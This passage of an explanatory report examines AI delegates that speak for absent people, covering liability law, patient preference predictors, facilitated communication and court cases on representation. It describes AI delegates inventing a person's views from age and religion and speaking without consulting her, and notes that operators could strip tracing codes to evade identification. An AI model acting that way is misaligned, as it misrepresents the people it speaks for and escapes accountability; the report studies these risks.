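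California has turned part of this reasoning into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The statute doesn't create a new right to sue, so Nadia would still have to show that the law recognises what happened to her as a harm.

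English courts have not yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a person may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if they present the chatbot as communicating for them or adopt what it said. The taskforce's statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

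Nadia can have less protection when software represents her instead of a person. If a company's employee had carelessly given away her $200, the company might have been vicariously liable, meaning it would have to answer for the employee's fault even if it had done nothing wrong itself. Vicarious liability can't apply to software, because an AI system has no legal duties to breach, so Nadia would have to prove that the company was careless in how it built, set up or supervised the delegate. English law imposes liability without fault for defective products, but this generally covers software only when it is part of a physical product and causes death, injury or damage to private property.

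She would also have to prove what caused the concession. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs, and that courts could draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records. A simulation that changed only Nadia's age and religion could show whether those details cost her the $200, but an expert would charge far more than that. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel suggests that liability for a chatbot's careless statements may be impractical to litigate, which would leave the basic questions unanswered for years.

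### A false portrayal that costs nothing

All these rules concern agreements or losses, so they offer Nadia little if the music room passed by thirty votes and her only complaint is the speech about prayer and early nights. Contract law's doctrine of misrepresentation protects the listener. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) explains that the doctrine requires a false statement by one party, or that party's agent, that leads the other to make a contract. Nadia is the subject of the false statement, so she has to rely on some other rule.

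According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), a defamation claimant in England must show, among other things, that the statement referred to her, that it reached someone else and that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. The speech meets the first two requirements but almost certainly not the third, since few people think less of a woman for praying and going to bed early. She would have a stronger claim if the speech had portrayed her as confused or bigoted, especially if she lost friends or work as a result.

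She would also have to identify someone who legally counts as the publisher. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce's final statement defines a publisher as anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Someone is more likely to qualify if they reviewed the text first, or deliberately deployed the AI to make public statements in the course of business. Enyo Law says that a clear warning about AI-generated text can affect whether the harm counts as serious. A warning might therefore protect whoever deployed the delegate, even if the neighbours still believed the speech.

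Some older cases come closer to Nadia's complaint, because they involve people who objected to words published in their name. In 1941, Oregon's Supreme Court allowed a man named Hinish to sue a department store for invasion of privacy. He said the store had signed his name, without permission, to a telegram urging the governor to veto a bill that threatened the store's optical business. In England, the singer Dorothy Squires won £100 from the *News of the World* in the early 1970s, on top of libel damages, because it had printed a first-person article under her name that she hadn't written. English copyright law still gives people a right not to have a work falsely attributed to them.

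In both cases, somebody knew who had written the words, but a person who deploys a delegate may honestly think it has consulted Nadia. The English right also concerns works that reach the public, so it may not cover a speech at a private tenants' meeting.

The American claim of false light has similar limits. It covers publicity that gives a false impression of someone, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. But the impression must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant must have known it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The statement must also generally reach the public at large, and thirty neighbours are probably too few. Some states, including Texas and Florida, don't recognise the claim.

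Discrimination law deals more directly with stereotypes. In 2001, British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma travellers for longer and with more suspicion than others, because many Roma were claiming asylum in Britain. The House of Lords ruled in 2004 that this was unlawful racial discrimination. Baroness Hale explained that the purpose of the law is to ensure that each person is treated as an individual, and that acting on an assumption about a group can be discriminatory even if the assumption is true of most members. British courts can also award compensation for injured feelings alone.

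This reasoning would help Nadia if the landlord gave her a delegate that invented her views because of her religion, while the delegates he gave secular tenants asked them first. It would be harder to use if his delegates guessed every tenant's views, because she would have to show that he treated her less favourably than the others. Housing rules in Britain and the United States cover religion but not age, so they wouldn't cover the part of the stereotype about her age. They also don't generally apply to a neighbour or niece who sets up a delegate privately.

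European data-protection law can apply to a false portrayal before anyone hears it. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic facts. One man learned that it had linked him with a party he wanted nothing to do with. The postal service hadn't passed this on to anyone, but he felt insulted and exposed and asked for €1,000 in compensation. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that people seeking compensation must show that a breach of the rules harmed them. The harm doesn't have to be financial or reach any minimum level of seriousness.

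This is the closest match to Nadia's situation, since the postal service also guessed an individual's opinion from their group. If her landlord did the same without a lawful basis, she could have his records corrected and claim for the distress it caused. The law doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so a claim against her niece might fail. Nadia would also need evidence of her distress. If she had laughed at the speech, she would have none, although she might still have been wronged.

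### Explaining and correcting

Someone can owe Nadia an explanation or a correction without owing her money. The secretary did nothing wrong by writing down what the delegate said, but is the obvious person to correct the minutes. Similarly, the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing in Christopher Pelkey's case, which would correct a decision without requiring his sister, the judge or the makers of the video to pay anyone.

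Whoever deployed the delegate is usually best placed to explain what it said. They can look up what its file contained, what instructions it had and whether anyone approved the speech. Asking the delegate why it mentioned prayer is less reliable, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its original answer. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the lawyers who led the European Law Institute's project, lists useful principles for automated decisions. People should know that a decision was automated, the decision should be traceable and come with reasons, and a human should review significant decisions. A tenants' committee could adopt similar rules for delegates without waiting for legislation.

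None of this works if Nadia can't find out who sent the delegate. Suppose it took part in the tenants' online forum under her name, and neither the landlord nor her niece admits to setting it up. The forum has the messages but can't identify the account behind them. The company that hosts the model has that information, but it doesn't know that one of its millions of conversations is about the music room dispute.

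Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to the account running it. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a message. The body then gives the code and the approximate time to the model company, which searches its logs for the conversation and finds the account. In the researchers' tests, this worked almost perfectly as long as the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection.

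An operator who wants to hide could have another program rewrite incoming messages to remove the code. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone in a phone call. If the operator removes these features, the agent can no longer respond sensibly.

The method couldn't identify a delegate that gave one speech and disappeared, because the authorised body has to reach the agent while it is still reading messages. It also doesn't cover agents that run entirely on their owner's computers. A tenants' committee would have to persuade a platform or the police to make the request, and they might not bother over a music room. Restricting who can make such requests still makes sense, because they could expose a tenant who uses a delegate because she is afraid of her landlord.

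Even a successful search would identify only an account. If that account belonged to a company that runs delegates for hundreds of landlords, the company would still have to tell Nadia which customer had requested her delegate and why the delegate had spoken without asking her.

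## When a group-based guess is more accurate than silence

Suppose the tenants respond to these problems by banning delegates. They still vote on the music room while the woman who works nights is at work, and now nobody speaks for her. As Low and Duys point out, groups often make decisions about absent people, who usually find out afterwards. Low and Duys want delegates for people who would otherwise be left out because of the cost of including them, not as replacements for people who already attend.

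The best argument for an imperfect stand-in is that silence also involves a guess. If a tenants' committee counts only the votes of those who attend a meeting, it acts as if the absent tenants wanted the same things. That may be a poor assumption, since an evening meeting attracts people with free evenings. An AI delegate given only a night worker's hours could still warn the committee that some tenants sleep during the day. This would be a guess based on night workers as a group, and daytime noise might not bother her, but otherwise nobody might have raised the issue.

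Guesses can also be more accurate about a group than about any one member. Suppose 40 tenants are absent and their delegates all argue for the group's true average. Nearly every delegate is wrong about its own tenant, but the errors roughly cancel out, so the committee gets a fair idea of what the 40 want overall. If the delegates all exaggerate in the same direction, the errors add up instead.

### How much exaggeration is too much

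A simple model, made for this report and not taken from published work, can show when an exaggerated guess becomes worse than silence. On its scale, 0 is the outcome if nobody speaks. The positions of a group's members follow a bell curve with an average of m and a standard deviation of 1. The stand-in's only information about a person is their group. It argues for a position of k × m, and that position becomes the decision. If k is 1, it argues for the group's true average, and if k is 3, it triples the real difference between the group's average and 0.

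To measure how badly an outcome suits the group, take each member's distance from it, square it and average the results. This mean squared error is the variance within the group, here 1, plus the squared distance between the outcome and the group's average:

error with the stand-in = 1 + (km − m)² = 1 + (k − 1)²m²

error with silence = 1 + (0 − m)² = 1 + m²

The stand-in does worse than silence when (k − 1)² is greater than 1. A caricature is therefore worse on average once it more than doubles the real difference (k above 2), however large or small that difference is. A stand-in that gets the direction wrong (k below 0) is also worse. With m = 0.5, the results are:

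| What the stand-in argues | Outcome | Mean squared error | Members it serves better than silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.25 | – |
| The true average (k = 1) | 0.5 | 1.00 | About 60% |
| Double the difference (k = 2) | 1.0 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Triple the difference (k = 3) | 1.5 | 2.00 | About 40% |

Even the accurate group average leaves about 40% of members worse off than silence would, and it removes only a fifth of the error. The rest comes from differences between members, so no guess based on the group alone can reduce it.

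Nadia's delegate went past the limit. Suppose silence would have left the committee at 5, the middle of its scale, and that 3 is the average for observant women of her age. That average is 2 points from the default, while a ban, at 0, is 5 points from it, so k is 2.5. A mild objection in her name would have served her group better than silence, but the speech for a ban served it worse. Nadia herself would have been better served by silence than by either one, because her 8 is closer to 5 than to 3 or 0.

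### When silence means something else

The comparison changes if silence helps the other side. Suppose the landlord counts every tenant who doesn't answer as agreeing with him, and his position is −2. With m still at 0.5, the error with silence rises to 1 + 2.5² = 7.25. The stand-in that triples the difference still has an error of 2.00, so even this caricature is much more accurate than silence. Silence would be more accurate only if the stand-in multiplied the difference by more than six.

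Silence might lead someone to phone Nadia, the absent tenant. If she answers and the committee acts on what she says, the error is close to 0 and every guess is worse. Often there is only a chance, p, that anyone will call. If the outcome without a call is 0, silence has an expected error of (1 − p) × 1.25, so an accurate group average is better only when p is below 20%. If the outcome without a call is the landlord's −2, the group average is better unless p is above about 86%. The stand-in may also reduce p, because a committee that has heard a speech in Nadia's name has less reason to call her.

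The model is very simplified. A real committee would weigh the speech against others and might discount it if it seemed exaggerated. In bargaining, an excessive demand can even help, since the other side will try to bring it down. The model also treats equal errors in either direction as equally bad and counts only the distance between positions, so it leaves out harms such as disrespect. It mainly shows that judging a group-based guess requires knowing what would have happened without it.

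### Patients who cannot speak

Hospitals provide the best evidence on this question because they often have to make decisions for people they can't ask. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue. They are supposed to make a substituted judgment, which means choosing what S would choose if she could.

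Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report on their review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

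Some evidence on discussion is more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of similar studies, gives a median agreement of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. It includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a crude alternative based on surveys of the American public. Their rule predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with the surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than those in the full review, but the surrogates' personal knowledge still gave them no advantage over a rule that considered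 only the patient's medical situation.

High accuracy can result from most people wanting the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted patients' choices in imaginary stroke cases 76.5% of the time. But kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between −0.02 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one scenario, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. Because 97.5% of the patients wanted it, guessing yes for everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

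Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If a hospital continues treatment by default, most of these people would get treatment they don't want unless they had left instructions. Stopping treatment by default would match the majority's preference, but its mistakes could be much worse, because doctors can stop an unwanted treatment later but can't bring back a patient who wanted to live.

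### Predictors built from group data

A better rule might account for differences between patients. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they suggested large surveys that would ask people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. The model would then relate these preferences to characteristics such as age, religion or education.

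The first version built with machine learning came more than ten years later. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, although the best accuracy was only 70.6%. A group-based guess can therefore be more accurate than a partner's guess, at least on one yes-or-no question. The test doesn't show that a demographic profile could represent someone in a dispute where their reasons and possible compromises also matter.

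Patients and relatives seem fairly open to group-based predictions of a patient's wishes. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) discusses a case in which a doctor cites a survey where 78.9% of patients wanted aggregate preference data to play a part in decisions about them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. But they wanted to decide for themselves how to use them, and some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care or that the predictors would be biased against minorities. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not predicted wishes.

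### The objection from bare statistics

Some people object to these predictions however accurate they are. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares them to a well-known legal puzzle in which a blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. The statistics make it very likely that the Blue Bus Company is responsible, yet most American courts would not hold it liable without evidence about this particular bus.

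Sharadin then imagines a patient who has refused palliative care in writing. The hospital provides it anyway, because 99.94% of people like her want it and the hospital thinks she probably misjudged her own wishes. Nobody recommends doing this, but it is hard to explain what would be wrong with it. The patient can't easily complain that she isn't getting what she wants, since in the example the statistics are a better guide to her wishes than her own statement. She also can't complain that the hospital ignored her document if her only reason for writing it was to get the care she preferred.

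One possible explanation is that the hospital failed to respect her autonomy. Another is that our discomfort is a mistake. Sharadin doesn't choose between them, but he concludes that if bare statistics are a serious problem in court, they should trouble us in hospital too. In *Messy autonomy*, John (2018) replies to Sharadin and shares the unease about relying on predictors in life-or-death cases.

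The imagined patient had already said what she wanted, but supporters propose predictors for patients who have left no clear instructions. The two defaults also differ. If Jane can't prove her case, the court can let the bus company keep its money. A hospital can't avoid deciding in this way, because both continuing S's feeding tube and removing it will have consequences for her. Refusing to use statistics may be reasonable when the alternative is a fair default or better evidence, but it is harder to defend when the alternative is a doctor's hunch.

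A tenants' committee usually has more choice than a hospital, because it can postpone the vote on the music room and send Nadia a message. If she had already told the committee that she was at 8, overruling her with a statistic about observant women of her age would be like overruling the patient's written refusal.

### Predictors built from a person's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor, called the P4, partly in response to such objections. They would further train a large language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. A predictor that uses only group data works for people whose wishes are close to their group's average. S's own writing might show that she would want to keep the feeding tube, even if most young women would not.

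Some critics say that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons and so can't respect her autonomy. Earp and colleagues reply that this would hold software to a higher standard than relatives. If S had told her husband shortly before her collapse that she would want a feeding tube in such a situation, the doctors would accept his report even if he didn't know why. This reply is fair for a predictor that has found S's own statement, but not for one that has inferred her wishes from her age, because her husband was reporting something she had said.

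*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If S had written an email about feeding tubes, her family could simply read it. If she had written only about films and recipes, it is unclear what a model could learn from them about a feeding tube. But families may not know that a relevant email exists. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give the example of a man who wrote in a 1990 email that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. A predictor that found this email would be useful even if nobody trusted its final estimate, because the family could judge the email for themselves.

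The team has not finished testing a full version of the P4, and other experiments give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 artificial patients based on real cancer patients' answers. Each patient made a series of choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. After seeing five of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 53% of the others correctly, little better than tossing a coin. It got 64% after seeing ten choices and 70.5% after seeing 28.

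The same model did better in Cheng and colleagues' *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, which used 605 artificial patients choosing between donor kidneys. It predicted choices correctly 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice and 80.0% when given five. Many of the patients probably had similar preferences, since so few choices were enough for fairly accurate predictions. Artificial patients may also be easier to predict than real ones, because a statistical model generated their choices.

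*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, which concerned their moral views rather than their own treatment. Giving language models 20 examples of a person's choices barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose one patient or the other, so the examples evidently contained useful information about the person that the language models failed to use. A personalised predictor may default to predictions based on people in general, as the digital twins in the Columbia study did. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised this concern about the P4. Earp and colleagues reply that training methods can give more weight to the person's data, though they agree that only testing will show how well this works.

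Earp and colleagues also argue that a predictor can be useful without being perfect, because it should be compared with what happens now. Critics answer that it should be much more accurate than relatives to justify the cost and the risks to privacy. Earp and colleagues accept that the case for a predictor would be strongest if it were that accurate, but think that one no better than a relative could still help patients who have nobody to speak for them. A confident answer from such a predictor could mislead doctors, so they want it to show how uncertain its answer is. They also mention a proposal to let a predictor draft a person's instructions while she is still well enough to correct them, which would replace at least part of the guess with her own answer.

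### A patient with nobody to ask

For some patients, none of this information exists. Sharadin's 2019 article describes Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man with throat cancer that has spread to his brain. He can't speak or swallow, and he has no family or friends. He will probably die within weeks without a feeding tube and an opening in his windpipe, and within six months even with them. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to prefer more treatment at the end of life and asks whether they should conclude that Mr T would want both procedures.

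That conclusion doesn't follow from the statistic. If 30% of Black patients and 20% of white patients wanted the procedures (invented figures), Black patients would be more likely to want them, but the best guess would still be that Mr T didn't. Assuming he wants everything done because his group wants somewhat more than another group is the exaggeration that a high k represents in the model.

A language model might make this mistake without anyone noticing. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found that GPT-4o often gave biased answers about pain treatment, access to care and where people want to die, depending on ethnicity, age or diagnosis. The researchers designed the questions to reveal bias, so ordinary questions would probably produce less.

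Even an accurate statistic needs careful interpretation. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, and attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. If Mr T shared this mistrust, he might want treatment mainly because he feared that doctors would otherwise neglect him, and he might answer differently if a doctor could reassure him. Medical records also often contain less about what marginalised patients want, so a predictor may have the least personal information about the patients it is most likely to stereotype.

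Someone also has to decide which facts the predictor may use. Sharadin thinks most people would accept religion, because it is central to many people's identity, but would reject a preference for basketball over American football, even if it predicted treatment choices equally well. People who agree on which facts to use may still disagree about how much each should count. Two reasonable predictors could therefore give opposite answers for Mr T. Sharadin suggests giving both equal weight as evidence, since choosing one would be arbitrary.

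This could leave the doctors with an estimate close to 50%, which would be very little help. But if several reasonable predictors all indicated that most patients in his position would refuse the procedures, the doctors would have some evidence about his wishes, which they can't get from his silence. They also can't wait for him to recover and tell them.

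## When false representation is worse than silence

Mr T's doctors have no way to ask him anything, now or later. Nadia is easier to reach, since somebody could knock on her door tomorrow. The main argument against sending a poor stand-in for her starts from that difference:

1. If nobody speaks for Nadia, her neighbours can see that she is missing.
2. If a stand-in speaks for her, they lose sight of this.
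3. People who think they have heard from Nadia won't go and ask her.
4. So a stand-in that gets her wrong can cost her a hearing that silence would have left open.

Suppose 12 of the building's 40 tenants come to a meeting and vote 7 to 5 against the music room. Anyone who dislikes the result can point out that most of the building took no part, and the committee might well vote again. Now suppose the other 28 tenants have delegates that were given only their ages and religions, and 23 of those delegates vote against the room. The result becomes 30 to 10 with full turnout, and hardly anyone will want to reopen it, although the committee has learned nothing about what the 28 tenants think.

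Low and colleagues, who built Habermolt, warn that agents could distort group decisions in this way while creating "the appearance of broad participation". They see this as damage to the legitimacy of democratic processes rather than to individual users. But it could also harm Nadia, because "Nobody asked me" is about the strongest complaint an absent person can make, and the committee could answer it by pointing to the speech made in her name.

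### Would anyone have asked?

Nadia's neighbours will notice her absence only if they expected her to take part. A committee of five will notice that she is missing, and so will a court that calls her name. An online forum open to everyone has no list of expected participants. Discussions on Habermolt, for example, have no fixed membership and people can join at any time, so others there won't notice when someone is silent.

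Neighbours who do notice her absence may still not contact her. Those who expect to win without her have little reason to, and a landlord who counts silence as agreement benefits from leaving her out. Someone is more likely to ask if only one or two people are missing, the others know them, and the vote can wait. If 28 tenants were missing on the night of a vote, perhaps two or three would get a phone call.

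How much Nadia loses therefore depends on how far the stand-in lowers the chance that someone will ask her. If the chance falls from 60% without a stand-in to 10% with one, she loses a great deal. If it was only 2% without one, she has almost nothing to lose, though the misleading 30 to 10 may still be a problem for the building.

No published experiment appears to have measured this effect. Researchers could give several committees the same decision and the absent member's phone number. Some committees would have an empty seat, some an AI delegate, and some an AI delegate with a notice that it hadn't consulted her. The researchers would then count the calls to her in each group.

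Most neighbours won't be surprised if Nadia's stand-in argues for a ban, because that fits the stereotype, so they'll have little reason to ask her about it. The man next door has heard her humming Schubert for years, and he might be surprised enough to ring her bell.

The stand-in might also affect whether Nadia comes to later meetings. Low and Duys accept that people sharpen their views and build civic habits by arguing things through, and that they could lose those skills by sending an agent instead. A tenant who has skipped two years of meetings because her delegate went may find it hard to speak up at the one that matters to her. This is less of a worry for someone who never went to meetings.

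### Being asked and then ignored

In research on sham consultation, people often value a say even when it can't change the decision, but having one can also make them more frustrated. The psychologist Robert Folger studied this in *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977). Participants worked for someone who gave them an unfairly small share of the earnings. Some could say what they thought was fair and others could not, and the shares either improved or stayed the same. His work is the usual source for what psychologists now call the frustration effect, in which people who have had a say and see no improvement can feel worse than people who never had one. Later researchers have generally found this effect to be rare.

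In 2012, Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel published a study of "pseudo voice", which occurs when managers invite employees' views without intending to consider them. The study was a survey of 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation. Employees used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their opportunity to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team.

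Employees with more opportunity to influence decisions generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager ignored them. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict. The researchers concluded that consultation can backfire if employees see it as a sham.

Their figures suggest only that being ignored cancels the benefit of being asked, not that employees would have been better off if nobody had asked them. When employees rated their manager's disregard below about 2.5, having an opportunity to speak was associated with speaking up more and, through that, with less conflict. Above 2.5, the researchers could no longer detect this benefit. The cause could also run the other way, since employees who rarely speak up may assume that their manager wouldn't listen.

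The survey also suggests that people don't always notice when others ignore them. Fourteen managers answered the same questions, and their average rating for disregarding input was 2.50, compared with 2.08 among employees. With so few managers, this is weak evidence. An employee who doesn't notice she is being ignored won't feel frustrated, so studies of frustration will miss some of the harm.

Neither study closely resembles Nadia's case. The participants and employees gave their own views and could resent getting no response. Nadia gave no view, and her neighbours may sincerely believe that they are listening to her. The studies are more relevant to a delegate that interviews her, records her 8 and argues for a ban anyway. If she found out, she might stop answering its questions, and it would have even less information for the next dispute.

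### Absent parties in American courts

American courts have had to decide whether someone can lose the right to a hearing because another person has already argued the same question. In *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), a Black family had moved into a white neighbourhood of Chicago, and neighbours sued to enforce an agreement among property owners that barred Black people from living there.

The agreement was supposed to take effect only if the owners of 95% of the street frontage signed it, but the owners of only about 54% had. In an earlier lawsuit, however, both sides had wrongly accepted that enough owners had signed. The Illinois courts held that the earlier lawsuit had settled the question for every owner in the area, including the people Carl Hansberry had got his house from.

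The Supreme Court reversed this decision. It held that a lawsuit can bind absent members of a group if someone in the suit adequately represents them, but that owners who wanted to enforce the agreement could not represent owners who wanted to be free of it. The Court didn't rule on whether the agreement was lawful.

Nearly 70 years later, *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) concerned two people who did want the same thing. Greg Herrick, an antique aircraft enthusiast, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for the plans of a rare 1930s plane and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then asked for the same plans and sued with the same lawyer. A federal appeals court decided that Herrick had been Taylor's "virtual representative", so Taylor couldn't bring his own case.

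The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this broad theory. Someone can adequately represent an absent person only if their interests align. In addition, either the representative must have understood that they were acting for the absent person, or the court must have taken care to protect that person's interests. Sometimes the absent person must also have had notice of the case. The Court worried that a looser test would let judges create informal class actions without the protections of real ones.

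A delegate that infers Nadia's view from her age and religion creates something like an informal class action for observant women in their sixties. Nobody has checked whether these women want the same thing or whether what the delegate says suits them. If Taylor's friendship with Herrick and their shared goal weren't enough to bind Taylor, being similar in age and religion to other women shouldn't be enough to bind Nadia.

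The two cases suggest a sensible principle for any dispute, that a person who was badly represented should be as free as one who wasn't represented at all. If the tenants' committee adopted it, Nadia could still say "Nobody asked me" after her delegate's speech, and the committee would have to treat her as someone it hadn't heard. In *Taylor*, the Court also required the party who wants to bind an absent person to prove that the earlier case does so. Similarly, a neighbour who wants to hold Nadia to the speech should have to show that the delegate consulted her.

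The principle wouldn't let people disown their representatives whenever they lose. *Taylor* allows courts to bind someone who agreed to be bound, or who is using another person to retry a failed case. If Nadia had briefed her delegate, let it vote and disliked the result, she couldn't demand a new vote on the grounds that she hadn't been there in person.

*Hansberry* and *Taylor* limit what a court may do to an absent person, but a right to be heard again doesn't guarantee that Nadia's neighbours will listen with an open mind. In *Taylor*, the Court expected that judges could often resolve repeated lawsuits quickly by following precedent. A committee might likewise let her speak and then confirm its vote in two minutes. She would also have to find out about the speech in time and make the effort to object. The Hansberrys had to take their objection all the way to the Supreme Court.

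### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication is perhaps the clearest example of how words falsely attributed to people can stop others from looking for what those people really have to say. It began in Australia in the 1970s and spread through American schools and care centres from about 1990. Facilitators supported a disabled person's hand or arm over a keyboard. Many of those they helped had autism and spoke little or not at all. With a facilitator, some seemed to write fluent sentences, and parents read what they took to be their child's thoughts for the first time.

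Researchers tested who was writing by controlling what each person saw. In a study published in 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures of everyday objects to 12 people with autism at a centre in New York State and asked them to type each object's name with their usual facilitator. A screen hid each picture from the facilitator, who was separately shown the same picture, a different one or none. If the person with autism was writing, the typed word should have matched their own picture every time. None of the 12 ever named a picture that only they had seen. When the two pictures differed, the typed word often named the facilitator's picture.

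The facilitators were guiding the other person's hand without realising it, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board. Other controlled tests produced similar results, and professional bodies in psychology and speech therapy have rejected the method.

By then, some of the messages had done serious harm. In Maine in the early 1990s, the facilitator Janyce Boynton helped a teenage girl type accusations of sexual abuse against members of her family, and the authorities took the girl from her home. The speech specialist Howard Shane then tested the pair. When the girl saw a key and Boynton saw a cup, they typed "cup". Boynton accepted the result, stopped using the method and later campaigned against it. In Michigan in 2007, a father spent 80 days in jail because of similar messages. The case collapsed after his daughter typed only meaningless letters in reply to questions her facilitator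 hadn't heard.

These accusations were the most dramatic harm, but people whose messages were harmless also lost something. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association warned in 2018 that the method can keep people from communicating in ways they could manage themselves, such as pointing to pictures or operating a device without help. Many of the people around them had been trying hard to reach them, and someone might well have kept trying if the fluent sentences hadn't made it seem unnecessary. This supports the argument from the empty seat better than anything yet known about AI.

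An AI stand-in differs from a facilitator in three ways. Nadia can tell her neighbours that the delegate got her wrong, which most people in facilitated communication could not do. Listeners may also know that an AI wrote the speech, whereas a facilitated message looked like the person's own physical act. Finally, a delegate is easier to test. The operator can change only Nadia's stated view, as in the test suggested for Leah's delegate. This is similar to showing two people different pictures, but it can be done before the delegate speaks to anyone.

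AI can make one disadvantage of the method worse. Each facilitator sat with one person at a time, but one company's model can supply the words for thousands of people. If the model makes the same assumption about all of them, their delegates will agree with one another, and a listener may take this agreement as evidence that the assumption is right.

A delegate can also influence an answer that does come from the person. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for children under 15. She leans towards a ban if it asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers can do. A test with two pictures wouldn't detect this, because the parent has no fixed answer to compare with what the agent reports. A better test would interview her both ways and show her the difference.

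### The reply from people who build delegates

People who build AI delegates can reply that the argument assumes someone was about to phone Nadia, while most absent people have no such friend. Low and Duys make this case for delegates, but they don't claim that a prediction gives an agent permission to act. They agree that predicting a vote does little to create legitimacy or distribute power, and that delegates will need new technical and social arrangements before they can act responsibly for anyone.

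The reply is strongest when a stand-in's statements are provisional. In the Habermas Machine, participants can't change a contribution within a round after submitting it. Habermolt's users can make edits at any time, and the platform immediately recalculates the group's position. Discussions also don't close automatically. In principle, then, a user can later recover anything she loses through a false statement on Habermolt, and she gains a place in discussions she would otherwise have missed.

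In practice, few of its users correct anything. Low and Duys concede that if people don't come back, the agent stops representing them and reflects the company that built its model, in a system that "looks participatory only on the surface". Low and colleagues suggest more frequent reminders, prompts when a user is already on the platform, and alerts for statements with a high risk of misrepresentation. They also want an agent's memory to be stored as separate items, so that users can trace which opinions each item influenced. These ideas would make it easier to correct an agent, but nobody yet knows how many more people would do so.

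Corrections also help only while a decision can still change. Habermolt can recalculate a statement in seconds, but a corrected statement won't help the tenants once the landlord has rented out the spare room. Low and colleagues studied a platform on which users had little to lose, so being able to revise statements there doesn't show how well delegates would work in a dispute with a deadline.

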